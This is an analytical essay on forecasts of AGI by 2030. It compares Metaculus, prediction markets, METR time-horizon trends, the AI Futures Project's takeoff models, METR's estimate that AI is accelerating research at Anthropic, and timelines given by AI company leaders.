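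Samotsvety's forecast is now nearly four years old, and expectations have changed since. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, and that AI is speeding up research, which could start a runaway loop. "As soon as 2027" is the early end of a forecast, so it doesn't give a probability for 2030.

According to thezvi, many forecasters were reconsidering their dates because a METR report had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. He says they should have done so months earlier, based on evidence that was already public. If he is right, part of any jump in forecasts that month came from forecasters updating late, not from a sudden change in AI.

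### Metaculus

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus. For a question about a date, each user draws a whole probability curve over the possible dates, and the platform averages the curves. The average gives much more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus's published rule keeps only the latest forecast from each user, numbers them from the oldest (1) to the newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to

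e^√n.

The weights rise steeply towards the newest forecasts. With 1,900 forecasts, roughly the number on the main AGI question, the newest 60 carry half the total weight and the newest 190 carry nine-tenths, so the effective size of the crowd is closer to 200 than to 1,900. The forecast can therefore respond to news within days, even if people who answered in 2021 never update their answers. But a few dozen users who react to a product launch can also move it a long way.

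The median dates for the weakly general system and for the full one, which must also assemble a model car, have moved as follows:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | About 2070 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2025 | 2027 | 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2020 figure for the weaker system comes from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The 2020 figure for the full system comes from 80,000 Hours, which gives it as 50 years away. The 2022 figures come from Hadshar, and the 2025 figures from *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*

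The table leaves out some reversals. When The Decoder's article appeared, the median for the weakly general system had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed with the question still open. This is only weak evidence against the forecasters, since a median forecast gives the event an even chance of happening after that date.

The forecast for the full version also moved back and forth. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, its 25% and 50% dates were 2029 and 2033, each two years later than a year before. By the second half of 2026, Metaculus listed them as 26 March 2028 and 8 November 2030, with a 75% date in October 2036. Linear interpolation between these dates, treating a year given alone as its midpoint, puts the probability of a full general system by the end of 2030 at 47% in early 2025, 34% in early 2026 and 51% in the second half of 2026.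 Sarma and colleagues wrote when the probability was lowest, so it was reasonable for them to say that such forecasts centred on the 2030s.

The latest median falls less than two months before the end of 2030, so the probability depends on whether "by 2030" includes that year. The same curve gives about 42% for a system announced before 1 January 2030.

The weakly general system has a higher probability. A June 2026 listing implied about 67% by the end of 2030. The later listing implies more than 75%, since its 75% date is 1 November 2029. But its 25% date was 23 September 2026, and about a third of its curve will lie in the past by the end of 2026. If nobody has announced such a system by then, removing that third and rescaling the rest leaves a probability of at least 63% for the remaining four years.

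Metaculus users also give a median of 28 months between the weakly general system and the first superintelligent AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the full general system. Medians can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, against about 1,800 for the weakly general system, but the order is still odd. Either users think a superintelligence might lack a robot that can assemble a model car, a task required of the full general system, or they answer each question without checking it against the others.

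### Prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 40 cents implies a probability of 40%. Traders who think the chance is higher expect to profit by buying the contract, which pushes the price up, and those who think it is lower bet the other way.

The price gives more weight to people with more money at stake. In a simple model where every trader stakes the amount that maximises the long-run growth of their wealth, the price settles at the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. If a trader with $1,000 believes 20% and another with $3,000 believes 60%, the price will be 50 cents. This weighting helps if the richer traders made their money by forecasting accurately, but not if they made it elsewhere.

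TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in January 2026, Kalshi traders gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and Polymarket traders gave a 9% chance of AGI by 2027. The article misdates Samotsvety's January 2023 forecasts to January 2026, so its other figures deserve some caution.

Both prices are imperfect measures of the probability of AGI. The Kalshi contract covers only OpenAI, so AGI built by Google or Anthropic would not count. That is a reason to put the probability that anyone builds AGI above 40%. Someone also has to decide whether OpenAI has succeeded, and the most obvious evidence would be an announcement by OpenAI, which has its own reasons to make one early or delay it.

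Interest also makes the price a less precise guide to what traders believe. Suppose a trader believes that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by a date four years away, and can earn 4% a year in a bank. A dollar paid in four years is worth 1/1.04⁴, or about 85.5 cents, today, so the "yes" contract is worth 0.30 × 85.5, or 25.6 cents, to this trader. A "no" contract, which pays $1 if AGI doesn't arrive by that date, is worth 0.70 × 85.5, or 59.8 cents. "No" costs $1 minus the price of "yes", so it is a good buy only when "yes" costs more than 40.2 cents. When "yes" costs between about 26 and 40 cents, the trader does better to leave the money in the bank.

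Likewise, a single price is consistent with a range of beliefs. If the Kalshi contract is treated as lasting four years, nobody who puts the probability between 30% and 47% has a reason to trade at its price of 40 cents. This is a particular problem for unlikely events. A trader who is certain that AGI won't arrive within four years has no reason to buy "no" until "yes" costs more than 14.5 cents, so a price of 10 cents on a distant contract may mean very little. For contracts that end within a year, such as Polymarket's, the range is only about four cents wide.

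A platform can remove most of this distortion by paying interest on the money tied up in contracts, as Kalshi has done. The 40% is then a better guide than the calculation above suggests. Manifold traders use play money, which earns no bank interest, but a four-year bet still ties up funds they could use on questions that settle next week.

AGI causes another distortion that ordinary events don't, because it may change what money is worth. Suppose our trader, still at 30%, thinks that an extra dollar will be half as useful in a world with AGI, since goods will be plentiful. Ignoring interest, a fair price for "yes" is then

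(0.30 × 0.5) / (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70) = 18 cents.

If the trader instead expects AGI to destroy jobs and make savings twice as valuable, the fair price is 46 cents. Interest payments don't correct for this, and nobody can work out the trader's 30% probability from the price without knowing how they expect AGI to affect the value of their savings.

### What forecasters gain from accuracy

Critics of long-range forecasting argue that forecasters have little reason to be careful about a question that settles years from now. Under the usual scoring rule, squared error, someone who believes 30% but carelessly enters 40% worsens their expected score by only 0.1², or 0.01. A habit like this would show up within months in a record of weekly questions, but a forecast on AGI by 2030 won't be scored until 2031, and then on a single result that could easily favor the careless number.

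Markets offer a partial answer, because traders can sell before the question settles. If a contract had followed the Metaculus forecast in 2026, someone who bought at 34 cents early in the year could have sold at 51 cents in the second half, a gain of 50%. But they would have profited by predicting what other traders would believe in a few months, which isn't always the same as predicting AGI. LEAP's peer-judged questions have the same weakness.

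The XPT provides a little evidence on whether rewards affect forecasts. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answer to the growth question in the tournament, which had incentives, as in the follow-up survey, which had none. Their low figures are therefore probably not due to unpaid forecasters taking less care. The experts' answers changed more, but too few of them answered in the tournament for the comparison to mean much.

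Skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to AGI. Hadshar writes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, to distant dates, or to events unlike anything in their experience. Specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), they did significantly worse. Skill at one kind of question did not simply carry over to a similar kind, though humans may differ from AI systems in this.

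The evidence so far suggests that superforecasters underestimate the speed of AI progress. 80,000 Hours notes that some of the XPT superforecasters' forecasts of the computing power used to train AI have already proved wrong, and in Todd's scoring of the past 18 months, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. The XPT superforecasters' 1% forecast for AGI by 2030 also dates from 2022, and LEAP's superforecasters now expect AGI sooner than the XPT's did.

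### Who chooses to forecast AGI

80,000 Hours raises the opposite worry, that Metaculus and Samotsvety attract people who are unusually interested in AI and so expect AGI to arrive sooner. Samotsvety acknowledges that its members who find AI important may have been more likely to join the discussion. Most participants had also at least skimmed a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the risk from power-seeking AI.

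If the people missing from Metaculus deserved half of the weight and would have said 10%, its 51% would fall to about 30%. But they may deserve less than half. People who follow AI closely may expect AGI sooner because they know more about AI, and over the past 18 months the less specialised forecasters have been further off.

Selection also can't explain why Samotsvety's forecast rose within four months, because the members hardly changed. Their September 2022 forecast of 32% over 20 years implies about 15% by the end of 2030 if AGI is equally likely in every year. In January 2023 they gave 31%. This rise accounts for about half of the gap between their January forecast and the XPT superforecasters' 1%. It happened after the XPT had closed, in the months when ChatGPT appeared.

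These groups' forecasts are not fully independent. XPT teams cited the Metaculus forecast, the AI Impacts survey and Cotra's estimates in their written arguments, and one team suggested deferring to people who had studied the question for longer. Eli Lifland, whom 80,000 Hours describes as one of Samotsvety's leaders, took part in Samotsvety's 2023 exercise and now forecasts with the AI Futures Project. Averaging those two groups' forecasts as if they were independent therefore counts some of his opinions twice.

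## Forecasts built from models of AI progress

The AI Futures Project publishes the equations that turn measured trends into its forecast dates. Anyone who disagrees with an input can change it on the group's website and see how far the date moves, which nobody can do with a survey answer. The forecasts still depend on judgement, because somebody has to choose the level of ability that AI must reach, the type of curve and many of the inputs. Different reasonable choices give dates before or after the end of 2030.

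### The time horizon

METR measures an AI system's ability by its time horizon, the length of the software tasks it completes at a stated success rate. Length is measured by the time a human expert needs. A system with a 50% horizon of three hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled programmer three hours, though the system itself may need only minutes.

METR uses human time as its scale because AI systems soon get nearly everything right on a new test, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, and scores on the harder test that replaces it aren't comparable with the old ones. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from steps that take a person one second to problems that can take an expert eight hours. This let it place GPT-2 and the systems of 2025 on one chart.

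For each system, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is roughly

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β controls how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.6, and on the same curve the 95% horizon would be about two minutes. A forecast therefore has to fix a success rate as well as a length. The AI Futures Project uses 80%.

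The horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled every 5.3 months on average from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and every 3.4 months from o1 to Opus 4.6.

The last measurement is very uncertain. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate its limit, and METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 is 4.8 months if the true figure is 5 hours and 2.1 months if it is 66 hours.

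METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every seven months. It then added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and found a much faster recent trend. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* puts that trend at a doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

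### From a trend to a date

The simplest forecast needs only a starting horizon, a doubling time and a horizon at which AI could replace programmers. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, as reported in Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos hits 3 hour METR horizon*. Suppose that the target is one work-year, or 2,000 hours. That is 645 times as long, which takes 9.3 doublings. At four months each, they take 37 months and end in May 2029. The same calculation with a target of three work-years, or with a slower doubling time, gives these dates:

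| Horizon required (80% success) | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | May 2029 | July 2030 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | Late 2029 | April 2031 |

Three of the four dates fall before the end of 2030. If "by 2030" means before 1 January 2030, only two do.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has used both the slowest and the fastest of these combinations. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he started with a three-year requirement and a 5.5-month doubling time, then changed to a one-year requirement and a 4-month doubling time in April 2026. In the table, this brings the date forward by 23 months, about 16 from the faster doubling and about 6 from the lower requirement. New measurements supported the faster doubling, and Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 had impressed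 him.

The table assumes that each doubling takes as long as the one before. But if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon becomes infinite, which cannot happen through steady doubling. The group therefore thinks the doublings should get shorter. If each takes 10% less time than the previous one, starting from four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The horizon then reaches one work-year in May 2028 and three work-years about two months later. Even starting from 5.5 months, it reaches three work-years around the middle of 2029, nearly two years earlier than in the table. Shortening each doubling by 10% therefore puts all four dates before 2030, and the data so far are too noisy for anyone to detect a change of that size.

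These dates also leave out any speed-up from AI that does AI research, and they cover only coding. Second Thoughts argues that METR's chart gives little evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the tasks are all software tasks.

### What the AI Futures Model adds

The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) relates AI ability to *effective compute* instead of to calendar time. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. METR defines the increase between two AI systems as the factor by which a developer using the earlier system's algorithms would have had to scale up computing power to match the later system. If a company doubles its computing power and finds algorithms that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute grows fourfold. A shortage of chips or money slows this growth, and AI that helps with research speeds it up. The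 model tries to include both effects, which the straight line leaves out.

The forecast then proceeds in three stages:

1. **Coding.** The model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) needs. This is AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give it up. As AI automates more of the coding, researchers can run their experiments sooner.
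2. **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose taste matches the best human researcher's. Its length depends on how good AI's taste already is when the AC arrives, and on how far a shortage of computing power for experiments holds the work back.
3. **Self-improvement.** AI now does all the research. New ideas get harder to find, while AI gets better at finding them. If the improvement in taste wins, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, and AI may pass from AC to superintelligence within months. If it loses, progress slows until the company gets more computing power. TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually all tasks, arrives during this stage.

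The speed-up can easily move a date from one side of 2030 to the other. The latest date in the table above, April 2031, is 52 months after December 2026. If AI made progress 1.7 times as fast from now on, those 52 months of progress would take 31 months, and the date would be mid-2029. That estimate is too early if AI's help has already shortened the measured doubling time, because the calculation would count part of the speed-up twice. The group found a related mistake in its own model and corrected it in August 2026.

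The group says that only some of the values in the model rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The main ones are:

| Input | Measured or judged |
|---|---|
| Present time horizons | Measured by METR, with wide error margins |
| Past growth in computing power and staff | Measured roughly |
| Present speed-up of coding from AI | Judged, from staff surveys and experiments that disagree |
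| Horizon or speed-up that an AC needs | Judged |
| Whether doublings get shorter | Judged |
| How fast research taste improves | Judged, with a little test data |
| Step from research ability to general ability | Judged, "very rough" |
| Final correction for what the model omits | Judged by each forecaster |

The forecasters run the model many times with different inputs, which produces a spread of dates. Each of them then adjusts the result by hand. In December 2025, Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the AC, and he moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had similarly moved the median from the group's previous model from December 2028 to 2030.

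### Replacing the time horizon

By August 2026 the group no longer gave the time horizon the most weight. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in the method. It is unclear what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve.

They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity they extrapolate is the uplift minus one. If it doubles every *d* months, the wait for an AC is

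d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)),

where *u* is today's uplift and *U* is the uplift of an AC. Kokotajlo's estimates are *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months. The uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the AC arrives in May 2028.

Today's uplift is uncertain. In an experiment by METR, AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 4. Anthropic's earlier surveys imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for the unusually strong Mythos Preview. An uplift of 4 with that doubling time gives an AC in May 2027, while an uplift of 1.04 with Kokotajlo's doubling time gives one in spring 2030.

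The third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the forecasters think an AC would bring in. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests into one number. But revenue also depends on prices and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker support for that date than it seems, because he chose the main inputs to all three. The group concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing. Lifland did see the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift values.

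### How the published dates moved

The group became widely known through "AI 2027", a month-by-month story published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. "AI 2027" is set close to the year that most of its authors thought most likely. Their medians were later because each also gave some probability to much later dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the AC, was 2030. A detailed story is also less likely to come true than its date alone. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that the authors gave one part of the plot, about the goals the AI systems adopt, a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

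The median dates for full automation of coding have moved as follows:

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | – | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 (AC) | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 (AC) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 (AC) | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In December 2025 the new model's dates were three to five years later than the old model's. The group attributes most of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. In April 2026 the dates moved about a year and a half earlier because of METR's faster trend and the strength of the latest coding systems.

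The August forecasts have very different tails, although they look similar in the table. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the AC would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Halstead's 80% range ended in 2050 and Lifland's in 2070. The probability of an AC by January 2030 was nearly 90% for Kokotajlo and 50% for Lifland. Halstead's inputs gave 70%, which he lowered to 60% because it felt too confident. All three use the same equations and talk to each other constantly. Their probabilities for AGI by 2030 were lower, since TED-AI comes after the AC.

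Since August, every forecast has also assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the forecasters had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some had assumed that they did not. Some of the change in the forecasts since April may come from this clarification.

In November 2026 the group moved to its present forecast, in which it expects the SAR in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Its probability of TED-AI by the end of 2030, on the same condition, must be at least as high. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had put the chance of the SAR arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

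### Progress at Anthropic

The largest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased AI systems, and interviewed about 15 employees. The work took about two and a half full-time staff, and METR accepted no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

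Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's systems have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement of the speed-up is "around twice", though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from AI's help with research, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR saw no obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

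Other defensible analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including the systems of all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's earlier systems may have understated their ability, or other developers may tune their systems more closely to the tests. If the first explanation is correct, part of the apparent acceleration is not real.

The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that progress on "messy" tasks may not have accelerated as much. METR also says its figure could be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much AI's practical usefulness grew.

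Outsiders can't check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

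In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July systems had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

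### From METR's estimate to 2027

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. A simple calculation gives the same result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and adding 80% of that increase (0.72) to the old rate of 1 gives about 1.7. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same calculation gives only 1.3.

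The difference between 1.3 and 1.7 matters because faster staff don't speed up progress by the same factor. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a programmer who works 1.7 times as fast doesn't get 1.7 times as many chips. If total progress is 1.7 times as fast, the gain in labour must be much larger.

The group then estimated when the SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
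|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 now | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste, extending the recent trend in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's chart of how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if AI can keep improving itself through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
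| Speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of the simple methods don't allow for further acceleration, so they would underestimate progress if AI keeps speeding up research. The first result becomes later if the model also has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

The group's own model had treated this speed-up as very unlikely. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive one, gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. Either the model was badly wrong or the 1.7 is too high, and a forecaster should allow for both. Suppose METR would report a result like this 60% of the time if the true factor were 1.7 or more, and 5% of the time if it were lower. Someone who began at 4% should then believe the higher figure with a probability of

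(0.04 × 0.60) / (0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.05) = 33%.

Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 treats the estimate as nearly certain. A reasonable defence is that the 4% came from a model with many guessed inputs and didn't deserve much trust either. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and reached no firm conclusion.

Some people outside the group were less surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the group uses, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The result therefore shocked some forecasters who had studied the question closely and confirmed what others expected.

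### Objections and answers

In June 2025 titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Lifland checked it for errors before publication and had already updated the model, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. titotal also advised readers to look for plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and avoid any that would backfire if the forecast was wrong. The AI Futures Project admitted some mistakes, paid titotal $500 for finding them and stood by its main conclusions. The forecasters wrote in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (AI Futures Notes) that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

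That answer is a convincing defence of modelling, but less so of narrow forecasts. A written model lets critics find mistakes, as titotal did, but its precision can hide how much depends on a few guesses, most clearly the choice of curve. The 10% shortening in the example above moved one date by nearly two years, and the group says that disagreement over the curve can lead to "vastly different predictions". Its switch to coding uplift reduces this problem, though estimates of uplift draw on the staff surveys.

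Witkin criticizes METR's measurements in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that METR's tasks can be scored by a program, involve no other people and rarely have consequences for mistakes, and that METR timed only a small and unrepresentative group of programmers. Lee similarly argues that in real work, people often disagree about what to do and whether it was done well.

Inaccurate timings alone would have a limited effect on the forecast. If METR's programmers were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the forecast would be too early by only one doubling time, four to five and a half months. Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem if the gap between the test and real work is growing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on tasks picked at random inside AI companies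 are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap isn't growing rapidly. Correcting for it would delay the dates in the first table by four to nine months. The same work puts horizons on easily checked software tasks at about 20 times METR's figure, so a single time horizon hides very large differences between kinds of work.

The objection about data from one company applies mainly to the November forecast. METR's estimate, the automation chart and the staff surveys all come from Anthropic, so methods that share these sources will tend to agree even if the sources are wrong. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, projected that Claude would lead research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and possibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. He also extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data, so his result adds little independent support.

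In the group's favour, a SAR needs to exist at only one company, so data from a leading company are the right data to use. METR also worked independently and saw evidence that the public can't see. A sceptic has to argue that METR misread this evidence, which is possible, since METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

### Slower models

Older models based their forecasts on the human brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to a brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median of 2050 for AGI. Davidson later added the effect of AI automating research and got 2040 with the inputs he chose. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

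GATE, a model from Epoch, uses the same general approach and gives a date of 2034 with its median inputs, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. That date comes from one set of inputs and isn't a probability, but treating it as a median implies roughly a 30% chance by the end of 2030, counting from December 2025. Assuming an equal chance in every year gives 33%, and a lognormal curve with the same spread as the one fitted to LEAP's dates gives 28%.

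In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When they supposed that AI had outdone human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would soon be able to do such projects.

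## What AI company leaders and staff expect, and why groups disagree

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates because of evidence that METR could get only inside Anthropic. AI company leaders see such evidence every day, and the press often quotes their dates for AGI, but few of those dates come with a probability. Someone who says "two to three years" may think AGI by 2030 is 60% likely or 95% likely.

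### What the leaders have said

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has changed his public forecast for AGI several times. In January 2025, he said AGI was probably three to five years away, in an interview that Kantrowitz (2025) published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. By December 2025 he said five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and he repeated that at Davos in January. In April 2026 he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. A few weeks later he said 2030, give or take a year. In October he told WSJ Magazine two to three years, which Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) interprets as 2028 or 2029.

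"I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in October. That is true of his estimates since December 2025. But in January 2025, his range ran from early 2028 to early 2030, with its middle in January 2029. The middle then slipped by more than four years, to 2033, before returning to April 2029 in his latest range, three months later than it had been 21 months earlier.

Getting a probability for 2030 from any of this requires a further assumption. If Hassabis means that there is a 50% chance of AGI inside his latest window and a 25% chance on either side, his probability is 75% by October 2029 and higher by the end of 2030. If the window is only his best guess and he gives a 10% chance to AGI coming after 2045, a lognormal curve gives about 63%.

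His co-founder Shane Legg does give a probability for "minimal" AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50% by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He had also given 50% by 2028 in March 2024, which ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) describes as already an old prediction that he stood by.

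Legg has kept his forecast at a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, which implies a higher chance per year as the deadline approaches. In March 2024, with 4.8 years left, it implied a chance of about 13% a year. In September 2026, with 2.3 years left, it implied about 26% a year. If he had kept to the first rate and learned nothing new, his forecast would have dropped to 28%.

Legg and Hassabis disagree less than they appear to, because they define AGI differently. Hassabis requires all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity, which Legg would call full AGI. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg expected minimal AGI in roughly two years and full AGI three to six years after that, or between about the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's range that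 month was the end of 2030 to the end of 2035.

IANS's *AI may reshape global power before 2030* reports that in February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 90% chance that what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within ten years. He put the chance of it arriving in one to three years at 50-50. This is one of the few statements by a company head that can be converted into a figure for 2030. A straight line from 50% after three years to 90% after ten gives 61% by the end of 2030, or 67% if he meant 50% after one year. Assuming a constant yearly chance between those points instead gives 67% and 75% respectively. In an essay a month earlier, which the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its own next generation.

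His latest remarks on timing came in September, when he called for a slowdown and said that even an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" would help (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). He gave no date or probability, but the value he placed on a year or two suggests he doesn't think those levels are decades away.

Sam Altman of OpenAI largely no longer treats AGI as a future event. Late in 2025 he told Kantrowitz that AGI was underdefined and that he wished everyone could agree we had "whooshed by" it. Kantrowitz recounted this in a question to Hassabis at Davos, which Marcus (2026) transcribes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis answered that AGI should not become a marketing term. Under a definition that counts AGI as already achieved, its probability by 2030 is 100%. Legg told the Financial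 Times in September that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, despite recent claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic polled its staff and commissioned the pollster Morning Consult to put similar questions to the public. According to NDTV, the staff poll received 1,334 responses between 9 and 12 August, and the public poll received 10,980 between 11 and 23 August, with the public responses weighted to represent US adults. The fullest account of the results is TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news report.

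| Question | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI can design, run and publish a study like a qualified professional today | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | About 90% | 38% |
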